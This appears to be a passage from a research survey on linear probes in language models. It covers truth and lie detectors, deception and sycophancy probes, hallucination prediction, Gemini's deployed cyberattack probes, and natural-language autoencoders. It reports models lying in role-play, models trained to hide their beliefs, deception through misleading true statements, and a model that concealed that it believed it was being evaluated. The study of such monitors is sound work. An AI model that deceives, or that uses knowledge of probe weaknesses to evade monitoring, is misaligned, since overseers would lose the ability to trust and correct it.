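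Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates. The first is 1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but a positive value would make a later layer predict "is". The model normally gets the noun's number from the third. A probe along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ separates singular from plural perfectly, because the first coordinate does.

Suppose we replace the component of "keys" along this direction with the component of "key". The first two coordinates change from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and the model predicts "is". The direction passes both tests, since it supports an accurate probe and editing it changes the output as expected, but the model does not use it in normal operation. The probe reads the information from the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output. The edit works because it also changes the second coordinate, which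 affects the output but normally carries no information.

Makelov and colleagues argue that edits of this kind need further evidence to support a claim of faithfulness. One useful kind of evidence is how the model normally computes the property. In the Othello model, Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer record which squares players have used. The vectors these heads write point almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. So, at least for empty squares, the model's ordinary computation produces the information that the probe reads.

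### Tracing the circuits that feed a probe

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, August 2026) develops a general method for this kind of tracing. Existing circuit-tracing methods approximate a model's feed-forward networks with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and follow each feature's contribution through the model to the score of the next token. The new method follows the contributions to a probe's score instead, so the resulting graph shows which features made a concept detectable in a given prompt.

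They compared the two kinds of graph in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Some features appeared only in the graph for the probe, some only in the graph for the next token, and some in both. They removed each group in turn. The results for Gemma were:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed (%) | Truthfulness score | Next token changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0 | 41.9 | 0 |
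| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100 | 41.8 | 100 |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38 | 2.9 | 67 |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms represent a concept and produce the next token. The separation is clear for toxicity, but it partly follows from the design, because they selected the features found only in the probe's graph for having no traced influence on the token. But removing the features found in both graphs lowered both scores the most and often changed the token, so some of the computation behind the probe also affects the output. For truthfulness in Llama, removing the features found only in the probe's graph had almost no effect on the probe's score.

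If an intervention leaves the next token unchanged, the model may still use the concept. For example, if a prompt quotes an insult from a harassment report and continues "The platform", the model may predict "removed" with or without a representation of toxicity. The concept could still affect a later sentence, or whether the model repeats the insult when asked.

Each graph explains the probe's score on one prompt, so it is a local explanation of a global classifier. Palit and colleagues found that the graphs for different prompts share a core of features and differ in the rest. A global account of how the model detects toxicity would naturally start with the shared core, since the other features may be specific to a prompt's wording.

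## Tests of probes on new kinds of data

Even when a probe and an intervention support the same global claim about a layer, the evidence covers only the kinds of text tested. Held-out examples from the same source show whether a probe memorised its training data, but they usually contain the same shortcuts. If the true sentences in a dataset are all shorter than the false ones, a probe that measures length will also do well on the held-out sentences.

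Tests on new kinds of data have exposed limits in probes that tests on held-out examples did not. Hallucination probes showed such limits when moved between questions and summaries, as did position probes when moved to a new drawing style. Truth probes show the problem best, because a series of studies since 2023 has tested them on data that earlier versions had not covered.

### Statements on six topics

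Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested whether hidden states reveal if a statement is true. They compiled 6,084 sentences on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replacing the number with one from another row gives the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

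The probe, a small network with three hidden layers, was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not learn facts about the test topic from the labels. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71 per cent for OPT-6.7B, an early open model from Meta, and 83 per cent for Llama 2 7B. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69 per cent on chemical elements to 92 per cent on cities. Giving OPT a few labelled examples and then asking it about a new statement produced only 54 per cent accuracy.

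The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT wrote. It labelled about 70 per cent of them as true, although human judges judged fewer than half to be true. Its accuracy did not exceed 64 per cent on any layer. Using some of these sentences to set a stricter threshold raised the best accuracy on the rest to 71 per cent. The layer that had worked best on the six topics was not the best on these sentences.

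### The word "not"

Few of the original sentences contained a negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes on LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Topic and layer | Affirmative sentences | Negated, no negated training set | Negated, after training on the other topic's negations |
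|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, layer 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Scientific facts, layer 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| Companies, layer 60 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Companies, layer 52 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

The probe's accuracy of 37.3 per cent was clearly worse than guessing. Reversing its answers would have given 62.7 per cent, so it was detecting something related to the labels. Adding negated sentences about the other topic helped only a little, even though the training data now also included the affirmative versions of the test sentences.

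Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels by requiring a sentence and its negation to receive opposite scores. In the same study, its accuracy was 50 to 57 per cent. The probe had met the requirement by detecting the negation. At the last layer, it gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that more data can fully solve the problem. Training a probe on labels requires sentences whose truth is uncontroversial, and among those sentences, the true ones are nearly always the ones that are commonly believed and easy to verify online. Separating these properties would require examples that are much harder to label.

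### How a probe learns the wrong direction

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the city named in the sentence is in the country named and −2 if it is not. A simple probe subtracts the average state of the false sentences from that of the true ones and scores new states along the resulting direction.

With only the two affirmative sentences below, the difference is $(1, 2) - (-1, -2) = (2, 4)$, which points in the same direction as $(1, 2)$. With all four sentences, the averages are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so the direction is $(1, 0)$.

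| Sentence | True? | Hidden state | Score along $(1, 2)$ | Score along $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | $(1, 2)$ | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | $(-1, -2)$ | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | $(1, -2)$ | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | $(-1, 2)$ | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmative sentences gets both negated sentences wrong. The layer encodes truth in its first coordinate, but the training data doesn't separate truth from the association between the two names. The association also varies more than truth does, so it dominates the score.

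### Cleaner data and a causal test

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) replaced the mixed collection with simple, uncontroversial statements in fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and added a matching set of negated statements. They suggested that some probes detect "close association", the property in the second coordinate of the toy layer.

They also checked whether probes merely detect likely text. For the city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely endings in non-factual text scored below chance on some datasets where likely statements tend to be false, so the truth probes must have detected more than likelihood.

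The best evidence for a general truth direction came from probes trained on comparisons of numbers. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained on "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" correctly classified over 95 per cent of statements about Spanish vocabulary, which differ from the comparisons in both topic and structure. Training on statements and their opposites generally improved transfer, as it does in the toy layer.

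Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with a mass-mean probe, whose direction is the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. Logistic regression can pick up an unrelated feature, as the earlier gender probe did with profession. The mass-mean probe avoids this if the unrelated feature is balanced between true and false statements, but it does not correct for unbalanced data, as the toy probe shows.

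In a causal test of the directions, Llama 2 was given a Spanish vocabulary statement followed by "This statement is:", and the probe's direction was added or subtracted at the end of the statement. An effect of 0 means the model's answer did not change, and an effect of 1 means the model judged a false statement to be true as confidently as it would a true statement, or the reverse.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
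|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference of averages had far larger effects, although both methods classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. The gap in effects was much smaller in the 70B model.

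The last row weakens the causal evidence, because intervening with a direction for likely text still changed many of the answers, even though that direction does not reliably classify truth. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in this vocabulary set, so the intervention could not separate them well. Repeating it on negated statements would have been a harder test.

### A general direction and one that depends on negation

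Marks and Tegmark left open whether models have one truth direction or a different one for each type of statement. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions account for most of the pattern:

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ always points from false to true, while $t_P$ reverses under negation. The toy layer has this form, with $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. In affirmative statements $p$ is always 1, so a probe trained only on them finds a mixture of the two directions.

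Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from statements on six topics, using layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. On held-out topics, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1, both for affirmative statements and for those negated with "not". $t_P$ had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families.

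A probe can also use information outside the two directions. After Bürger and colleagues removed both, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Each topic seems to have its own cues, so a probe trained on one topic may learn those cues instead of the two directions.

Their classifier uses a statement's position along $t_G$ and along another direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, because the best threshold differs slightly between these two kinds of statement. They trained it only on simple statements and then tested it on lies that Llama 3 8B told in role-play. In one scenario, an estate agent who needs a sale tells a buyer that a house with termites has no known bug problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

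| Method | Unseen topics | Role-play lies and honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Difference of averages | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 | 73 |

Logistic regression did as well as the new classifier on unseen topics but about 15 points worse on the role-play replies, so transfer between topics did not predict transfer to lies. The 94 per cent figure covers only half of the model's 208 replies, the 49 unambiguous lies and 55 unambiguous honest replies.

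Models may develop a general truth direction because it helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to occur together, as did false ones, so distinguishing the two kinds of text helped the network predict what came next. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements linearly.

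### When a true answer breaks an instruction

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues (2026) built tests that put truth in conflict with an instruction, which the plain statements in these datasets never do. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its default role as an assistant, even when the model was playing someone who believes the answer.

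Researchers asked models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and collected 8,916 replies from three models. In the first test, the false replies came after a character's prompt and the true ones came after the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the second test, both kinds of reply came after the character's prompt.

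Three further tests used cases where truth conflicted with a property that may correlate with it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt made false answers more likely. In the belief test, the character privately held a false belief but was not told to voice it. In the compliance test, the prompt asked for the answer to "7+6" in square brackets, and the probe had to rank the correct "(13)" above the incorrect "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

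| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| State at the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New training mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

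The first two probes are logistic regressions trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words, so they don't test Bürger and colleagues' own two-direction classifier. Training on both kinds of statement had solved the problem of negation. But an AUROC of 0.070 means that the probe ranked the false answer above the true one in 93 per cent of comparisons. The direction that seemed to represent truth in plain statements was strongly mixed with compliance.

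The new training mixture keeps the statements in chat format and adds questions that the model must answer falsely. It includes both the true and the false answer to each question, labeled by truth, so a probe that tracked compliance or likelihood would get these labels wrong. The perfect scores on those tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The score of 0.976 with the same character prompt is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

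Other correlates probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests of correlates but scored only 0.171 when both kinds of reply followed the character's prompt.

Lies that a model learns in training may also differ from lies that a prompt requests. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 open models, and all four detected prompted lies better in more capable models. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to state the opposite of their hidden beliefs. Both detectors that use hidden states did much worse on these models. A judge that read the models' written reasoning stayed at 0.82 balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

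### Probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Similar drops occur with probes for other behaviours. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). They chose layers using the training data and based their conclusions mainly on data of a different kind. The table shows the best of five probes on each new dataset, so the last column slightly overstates their performance.

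| Behaviour | New data | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Identical answers, different situations | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Deception | Different answers, same situation | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| High stakes | Real conversations instead of synthetic prompts | 0.993 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic instead of cities, translations and companies | 0.976 | 0.879 |

In the deception training data, the honest and deceptive examples used identical assistant responses, and only the prompt determined whether a response counted as deceptive. The first new dataset has the same design, and the probe transferred to it almost perfectly. In the second, the character always has an incentive to lie, and the examples differ in whether the answer is honest or deceptive. The probe transferred much less well to this dataset, so testing on the first alone would have greatly overestimated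 the range of data on which it works.

The sycophancy score may partly reflect agreement with the user. In the training data, 29 per cent of the non-sycophantic replies also agreed with the user, because the user was right. A probe that detected only agreement would rank 71 per cent of pairs correctly and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of $0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855$. If the arithmetic data have a similar composition, the sycophancy score of 0.879 is barely better. Bajwa and Poesio note that they did not check for this shortcut.

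They attribute scoring lower than earlier studies mostly to their model's small size. On the same real conversations, an earlier probe for high stakes reached about 0.96 with a 70-billion-parameter model. But they also cite that study's finding that one probe improved only from 0.887 to 0.916 when model size increased from 8 to 70 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

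### Coverage of the training data

More training examples may not help if they are all the same kind. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The main model was Gemma 3 27B.

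The study measures how much data a probe needs by its half-gain size, the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high stakes and for harm, but 164 for instructions. Instructions might be harder to learn about, but their test data also covered six kinds of conversation instead of four, which alone might increase the number of examples needed.

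Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation, on all kinds together, and on all kinds except the one used for testing. The figures for the share of gain compare probes trained without the tested kind to probes trained on all kinds.

| | High stakes | Harm | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, same kind only, synthetic data | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, same kind only, real data | 12 | 9 | 17 |
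| AUROC on other kinds, synthetic data | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC on other kinds, real data | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Share of gain without the tested kind, real data | 95% | 76% | 51% |

The three concepts require similar amounts of data within one kind of conversation. For instructions, however, examples from one kind of conversation help much less with other kinds. In the synthetic data, instructions required almost ten times as many examples as the other concepts when the kinds were mixed, but only about 1.6 times as many when all the examples were of one kind. On a logarithmic scale, poor transfer between kinds accounts for 79 per cent of the difference in the synthetic data and 66 per cent in real conversations.

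Checkervarty also proposes a rough way to predict the extra data need. If a concept covers $K$ kinds of conversation and the AUROC on other kinds is $T$, a mixed set needs about

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a set of the tested kind alone. With the real data for instructions, this gives $1 + 2 \times 5 \times 0.41 = 5.1$, and the measured median was 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 real test sets, but for only 8 of 13 synthetic ones. The study covers only three concepts, so it is unclear how well the rule extends to others.

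### Would sparse features transfer better?

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. If so, a probe on a few features should need less data than a probe on the raw hidden state, and should pick up fewer properties that merely correlate with the target concept.

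*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether probes on sparse autoencoder features outperform ordinary probes when data is scarce, classes are unbalanced, labels are noisy, or test data differs from the training data. The sparse probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. The autoencoders available at the time therefore did not generally fix poor transfer, though better ones might.

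### Why a probe may fail to transfer

A probe may fail on new data because it learned something correlated with the property instead of the property itself, because the model represents the property in several ways, or because the label covers several properties. Each explanation implies a different global claim about the model, and a low score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

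If the probe learned a correlate, training on data that break the correlation should produce a single probe that works on both old and new kinds of data. This happened when von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model had to answer falsely to the training data. Llama 3.3 had a direction that separated true from false answers in all the tests, and the earlier probes had missed it because of their training data.

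If a model represents a property in several ways, separate probes can succeed where a joint one fails. Suppose a layer encoded only whether the city and country in a sentence belong together and whether the sentence contains "not". One linear probe could classify all the affirmative sentences and another all the negated ones, but no single linear probe could classify both. Marks and Tegmark found something close to this in Llama 2 13B, where true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated in the same direction.

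The same direction can also be described as either a correlate of truth or a second representation of it. For simple statements, Bürger and colleagues' $t_P$ indicates whether the sentence would be true without its "not". It could be called a truth direction that depends on negation or a direction for facts that belong together. Choosing between these descriptions would require sentences for which they predict different results.

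A better probe may not help when the label covers several properties. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A truth probe could classify every such statement correctly and still miss the deception. The label "failed to follow the instruction" is also broad, since it covers both refusing a harmless request and answering from the wrong document.

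Training a probe on every kind of data at once can hide this problem, because the probe may learn a separate cue for each kind. Checkervarty's probes reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts, including instructions, when they were trained on the same kinds of data they were tested on. Leaving one kind out of training at a time is more informative. The 51 per cent figure for instructions suggests that such a probe supports claims about the failures in its training data, but only much weaker claims about other kinds of failure to follow instructions.

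## Probes applied to single inputs

A trained probe gives a score for every new input. Suppose a probe for false answers gives a model's answer a score of 0.9. The score means that the answer's hidden state resembles the states of false answers in the probe's training data. It does not explain why the model gave that answer. The score could be 0.9 whether the model misread the question or had learned a wrong date.

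A linear probe's score is relatively easy to explain because it is just a sum of weighted coordinates. Researchers can trace each term to an attention head, and then to the tokens that head attended to.

### Dividing a probe's decision among heads and tokens

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to identify the relation between two things named in a sentence, such as a bridge and the river it crosses. They gave a language model the sentence with both names blanked out and asked it to fill them in. The probes used the model's internal state just before it wrote the second name.

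The probes had to choose between five relations after training on five examples of each, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the full attention state reached 86.8 per cent accuracy, and probes on the separate head outputs reached 91.1 per cent. Accuracy fell to 64.6 per cent when the probes used only what each head drew from the last token of the first name, so other tokens supplied much of the useful information.

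Each probe used only the 3,000 coordinates per relation that best separated its training examples. Treating the heads individually gives many more coordinates to choose from, which may explain some of the improvement.

Let $x_m$ be the $m$-th coordinate that the probe reads, and let $W_{c,m}$ be its weight for relation $c$. If the probe predicts relation $\hat{c}$, the first step is to compare that relation's weights with an average over the other relations:

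$$\Delta W_m = W_{\hat{c},m} - \sum_{c \neq \hat{c}} \pi_c W_{c,m}$$

The shares $\pi_c$ add up to 1 and are larger for relations that the probe considers more likely. HeadScore adds up the terms that come from one head:

$$\mathrm{HeadScore}(h) = \sum_{m \in h} \Delta W_m\, x_m$$

Each head output is itself a sum over tokens, so $x_m = \sum_j x_m(j)$, where $x_m(j)$ is the part that comes from token $j$. This part depends on both the attention weight and the token's value vector. TokenScore adds up the terms for one token across all heads:

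$$\mathrm{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_m \Delta W_m\, x_m(j)$$

For example, suppose that a probe chooses between the relations "crosses" and "part of", and predicts "crosses". It reads one coordinate from each of two heads, with $\Delta W = (2, -0.5)$. The text has two tokens, "The" and "crosses". They contribute 0.1 and 1.0 to the first head's coordinate, and 0.7 and 0.3 to the second's. Multiplying by $\Delta W$ gives:

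| | From "The" | From "crosses" | HeadScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Head 2 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| TokenScore | −0.15 | 1.85 | Total: 1.70 |

Both sets of scores add up to 1.70, the probe's margin for "crosses" if its constant terms are zero. This margin corresponds to a probability of 0.85. Most of the evidence came from the token "crosses" through head 1, while head 2 counted slightly against the prediction.

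Popovič and Färber stress that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's internal computation. Head 1 would have the same HeadScore even if no later layer used the coordinate it writes. TokenScore also measures the contribution of a position in the text rather than of a word alone, because the state at "crosses" includes information from earlier words.

Heads often carry overlapping information, so the scores also depend on the particular probe that researchers train. Popovič and Färber trained a new probe on a few examples for every test episode.

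HeadScores from many inputs can still reveal a general pattern. In a harder test with 16 relations, F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 39.8 per cent for "part of" to 99.2 per cent for "constellation". Probes were more precise for relations where a few heads accounted for most of the HeadScore. Popovič and Färber treat this concentration as a property of the probes, and their correlations do not establish its cause.

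### Attention weights for the same sentence

Popovič and Färber also showed TokenScores beside average attention weights for a sentence about a bridge. The probe correctly predicted "crosses", and TokenScore was high for "crosses the river" and "Bridge". In examples they checked by hand, TokenScore was highest on relevant words more often than attention weights or a gradient-based measure were.

Suppose that in the toy example, the two heads give "The" attention weights of 0.8 and 0.7, and "crosses" 0.2 and 0.3. A heatmap of the averages would show 0.75 for "The" and 0.25 for "crosses", although "The" counted slightly against the prediction. TokenScore avoids this error because it includes the value vectors and can be negative.

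The attention weights would be the same whichever relation the probe predicted, so they can't explain why it predicted "crosses" rather than "part of". But they are part of the model's own computation, whereas $\Delta W$ comes from a classifier that the model never uses. Neither the attention weights nor $\Delta W$ shows why the model wrote a particular name in the blank.

The high score for "Bridge" may simply reflect an association between the word and the relation. To test for this, Popovič and Färber compared TokenScores with how characteristic each word was of the predicted relation in the training examples. The average rank correlation was only about 0.1, and 5 to 8 per cent of errors met their criteria for strong alignment. However, nearly half of the positive TokenScore fell on characteristic words. Word associations therefore seem to contribute to the probes' decisions but not to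 determine most of them.

### Comparing signals on the same inputs

Other researchers have compared attention, attribution and hidden states by how well each detects wrong answers. An early example is Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*. They recorded four signals as the model was about to write the first token of its answer, and trained a separate classifier on each:

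- the probabilities of possible first tokens
- the importance of each question token according to Integrated Gradients, a method that divides an output probability among the input tokens
- self-attention scores from the last layer
- activations from the last layer's feed-forward network

On questions about birthplaces, the AUROC for Falcon 40B, an open model, was 0.81 with attention scores and 0.76 with activations. Both signals gave an AUROC above 0.70 for most combinations of model and dataset. Output probabilities did slightly worse, and token attributions performed close to chance more than half the time.

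The poor result for attributions is surprising given Snyder and colleagues' motivating example. When Falcon 40B correctly named the island where the town of Sliema lies, the attributions were concentrated on "town" and "island". When it gave a wrong answer about a guardian of Scotland, they were spread across the question. That contrast evidently was not reliable enough across other questions to identify errors.

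AUROC measures how well attributions and attention scores detect a model's errors, not how well they explain its answers. An accurate attribution can still be a poor error detector. If a model gives a wrong answer because it relied heavily on one word, an accurate attribution would be concentrated on that word, just as it might be for a correct answer. Attention scores can help detect an error without showing what caused it.

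*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compares linear probes on hidden states with attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. Attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.16 bits, while three equal weights have 1.58 bits. The table shows the range of AUROCs across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

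| Dataset | Linear probe | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.904–0.915 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval (questions with a supporting text) | 0.997–0.998 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.639–0.774 |

The probes did better than attention entropy in every case, but each probe learned from labelled examples and received thousands of coordinates, whereas attention entropy was a single number averaged over a layer's heads, with no training. A probe on the attention weights of all heads would be a fairer comparison. Aiersilan also reports each probe at its best layer, which probably inflates the scores a little, since each test set had only about 80 items.

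Attention entropy worked well only on HaluEval. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the text supports the answer. Length is another possible explanation, because attention can spread over more tokens in a longer text. If HaluEval's false answers tend to be longer than its true ones, entropy could distinguish them even if attention doesn't concentrate on the evidence.

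The benchmarks supplied all the answers, true and false, so the models did not produce these errors themselves. The results show that a probe can use hidden states to distinguish true answers from false ones on familiar kinds of data, but not that it can detect when a model is about to make a mistake of its own. Aiersilan also trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so the results do not address the transfer failures described in the previous section.

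### Predicting errors before the answer

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, tested probes on errors that models made themselves. Their probes use the hidden states of the prompt to predict whether the model will answer incorrectly before the model generates any text.

One study compared a linear probe on the average hidden state of all prompt tokens with an attention-pooled probe. It also tested two kinds of label. A binary label records whether the model's answer is wrong when it always chooses the most likely next token. A soft label records the share of wrong answers among ten random samples. If three of the ten are wrong, the soft label is 0.3, while the binary label may be 0.

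The table shows AUROCs averaged over five models with up to 9 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Linear, binary labels | Attention-pooled, binary labels | Attention-pooled, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.629 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Natural Questions | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.729 |
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 0.577 | 0.622 | 0.650 |

Miftakhova and Zaytsev report an advantage over linear probes of up to 23.1 points on a 100-point scale, but the largest gap in their main results is 21.5 points. Switching to soft labels accounts for 3.2 of those points. With the same binary labels, the largest gap is 18.3 points.

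The attention-pooled probe's advantage over the linear probe also varies considerably. On HotpotQA, the attention-pooled probe for the smallest Qwen model did 2.5 points worse than the linear probe when both used binary labels. On a multiple-choice test with the same model, the attention-pooled probe did no better than guessing, while the linear probe scored 0.639. The linear probe may also have been at a disadvantage in the main comparison, because it read the last layer, and intermediate layers were often the most informative for attention-pooled probes.

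A probe score computed from the prompt, before the model answers, can't explain why the model gave a particular answer. If the model samples a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, the prompt's hidden states are the same both times, so the score is too. Soft labels are a better fit because they train the probe to estimate how often the model fails on a prompt. The probe's learned token weights help explain how the probe reached that estimate, but they don't explain why the model fails.

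### Probes in Gemini

Some companies already use probes to monitor their models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that the company deployed in Gemini, Google's language model. Probes add little computation because Gemini computes the hidden states anyway.

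The main difficulty was that a prompt may be up to a million tokens long, with the harmful request in only a small part of it. Suppose ten tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 8 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.91, so a probe that averages over tokens would treat the prompt as harmless.

Kramár and colleagues therefore took an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and used the highest average, which would be 8 in this example. They called this their selected probe, and the table compares it with other detectors. The weighted error covers nine kinds of test data and counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

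| Detector | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention-pooled probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention-pooled probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| Selected probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Without such training, the attention-pooled probe failed, which shows that learned weights alone do not prevent a small harmful passage from being diluted.

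In Kramár and colleagues' full results, Gemini 2.5 Flash outperformed every probe, although they introduce their probes as performing better than language models. The best arrangement used a probe to decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars were wide.

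Even an accurate probe can be wrong about most of the prompts it flags if attacks are rare. The selected probe missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks and flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts. If 100 in a million short prompts were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about one in 78 flagged prompts would be an attack. A high score is therefore a reason to examine a prompt further, but it does not reliably show that the prompt is an attack.

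When the probe flags a prompt, the highest-scoring window could show a reviewer which ten tokens triggered the flag. This would be a useful local explanation of the probe's decision, but it would not explain Gemini's response. The probe reads only the user's input, so its score is the same whether Gemini helps with the attack or refuses.

### Turning hidden states into text

Researchers can try to translate a hidden state into a written description instead of testing it for a property chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, developed at Anthropic.

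The method uses two copies of the language model under study. The first learns to describe a hidden state in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the state. This training requires no labels, unlike training a probe.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to look for problems in the model's behaviour. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Someone could have used a conventional probe to look for this too, but only after thinking of the possibility and collecting examples.

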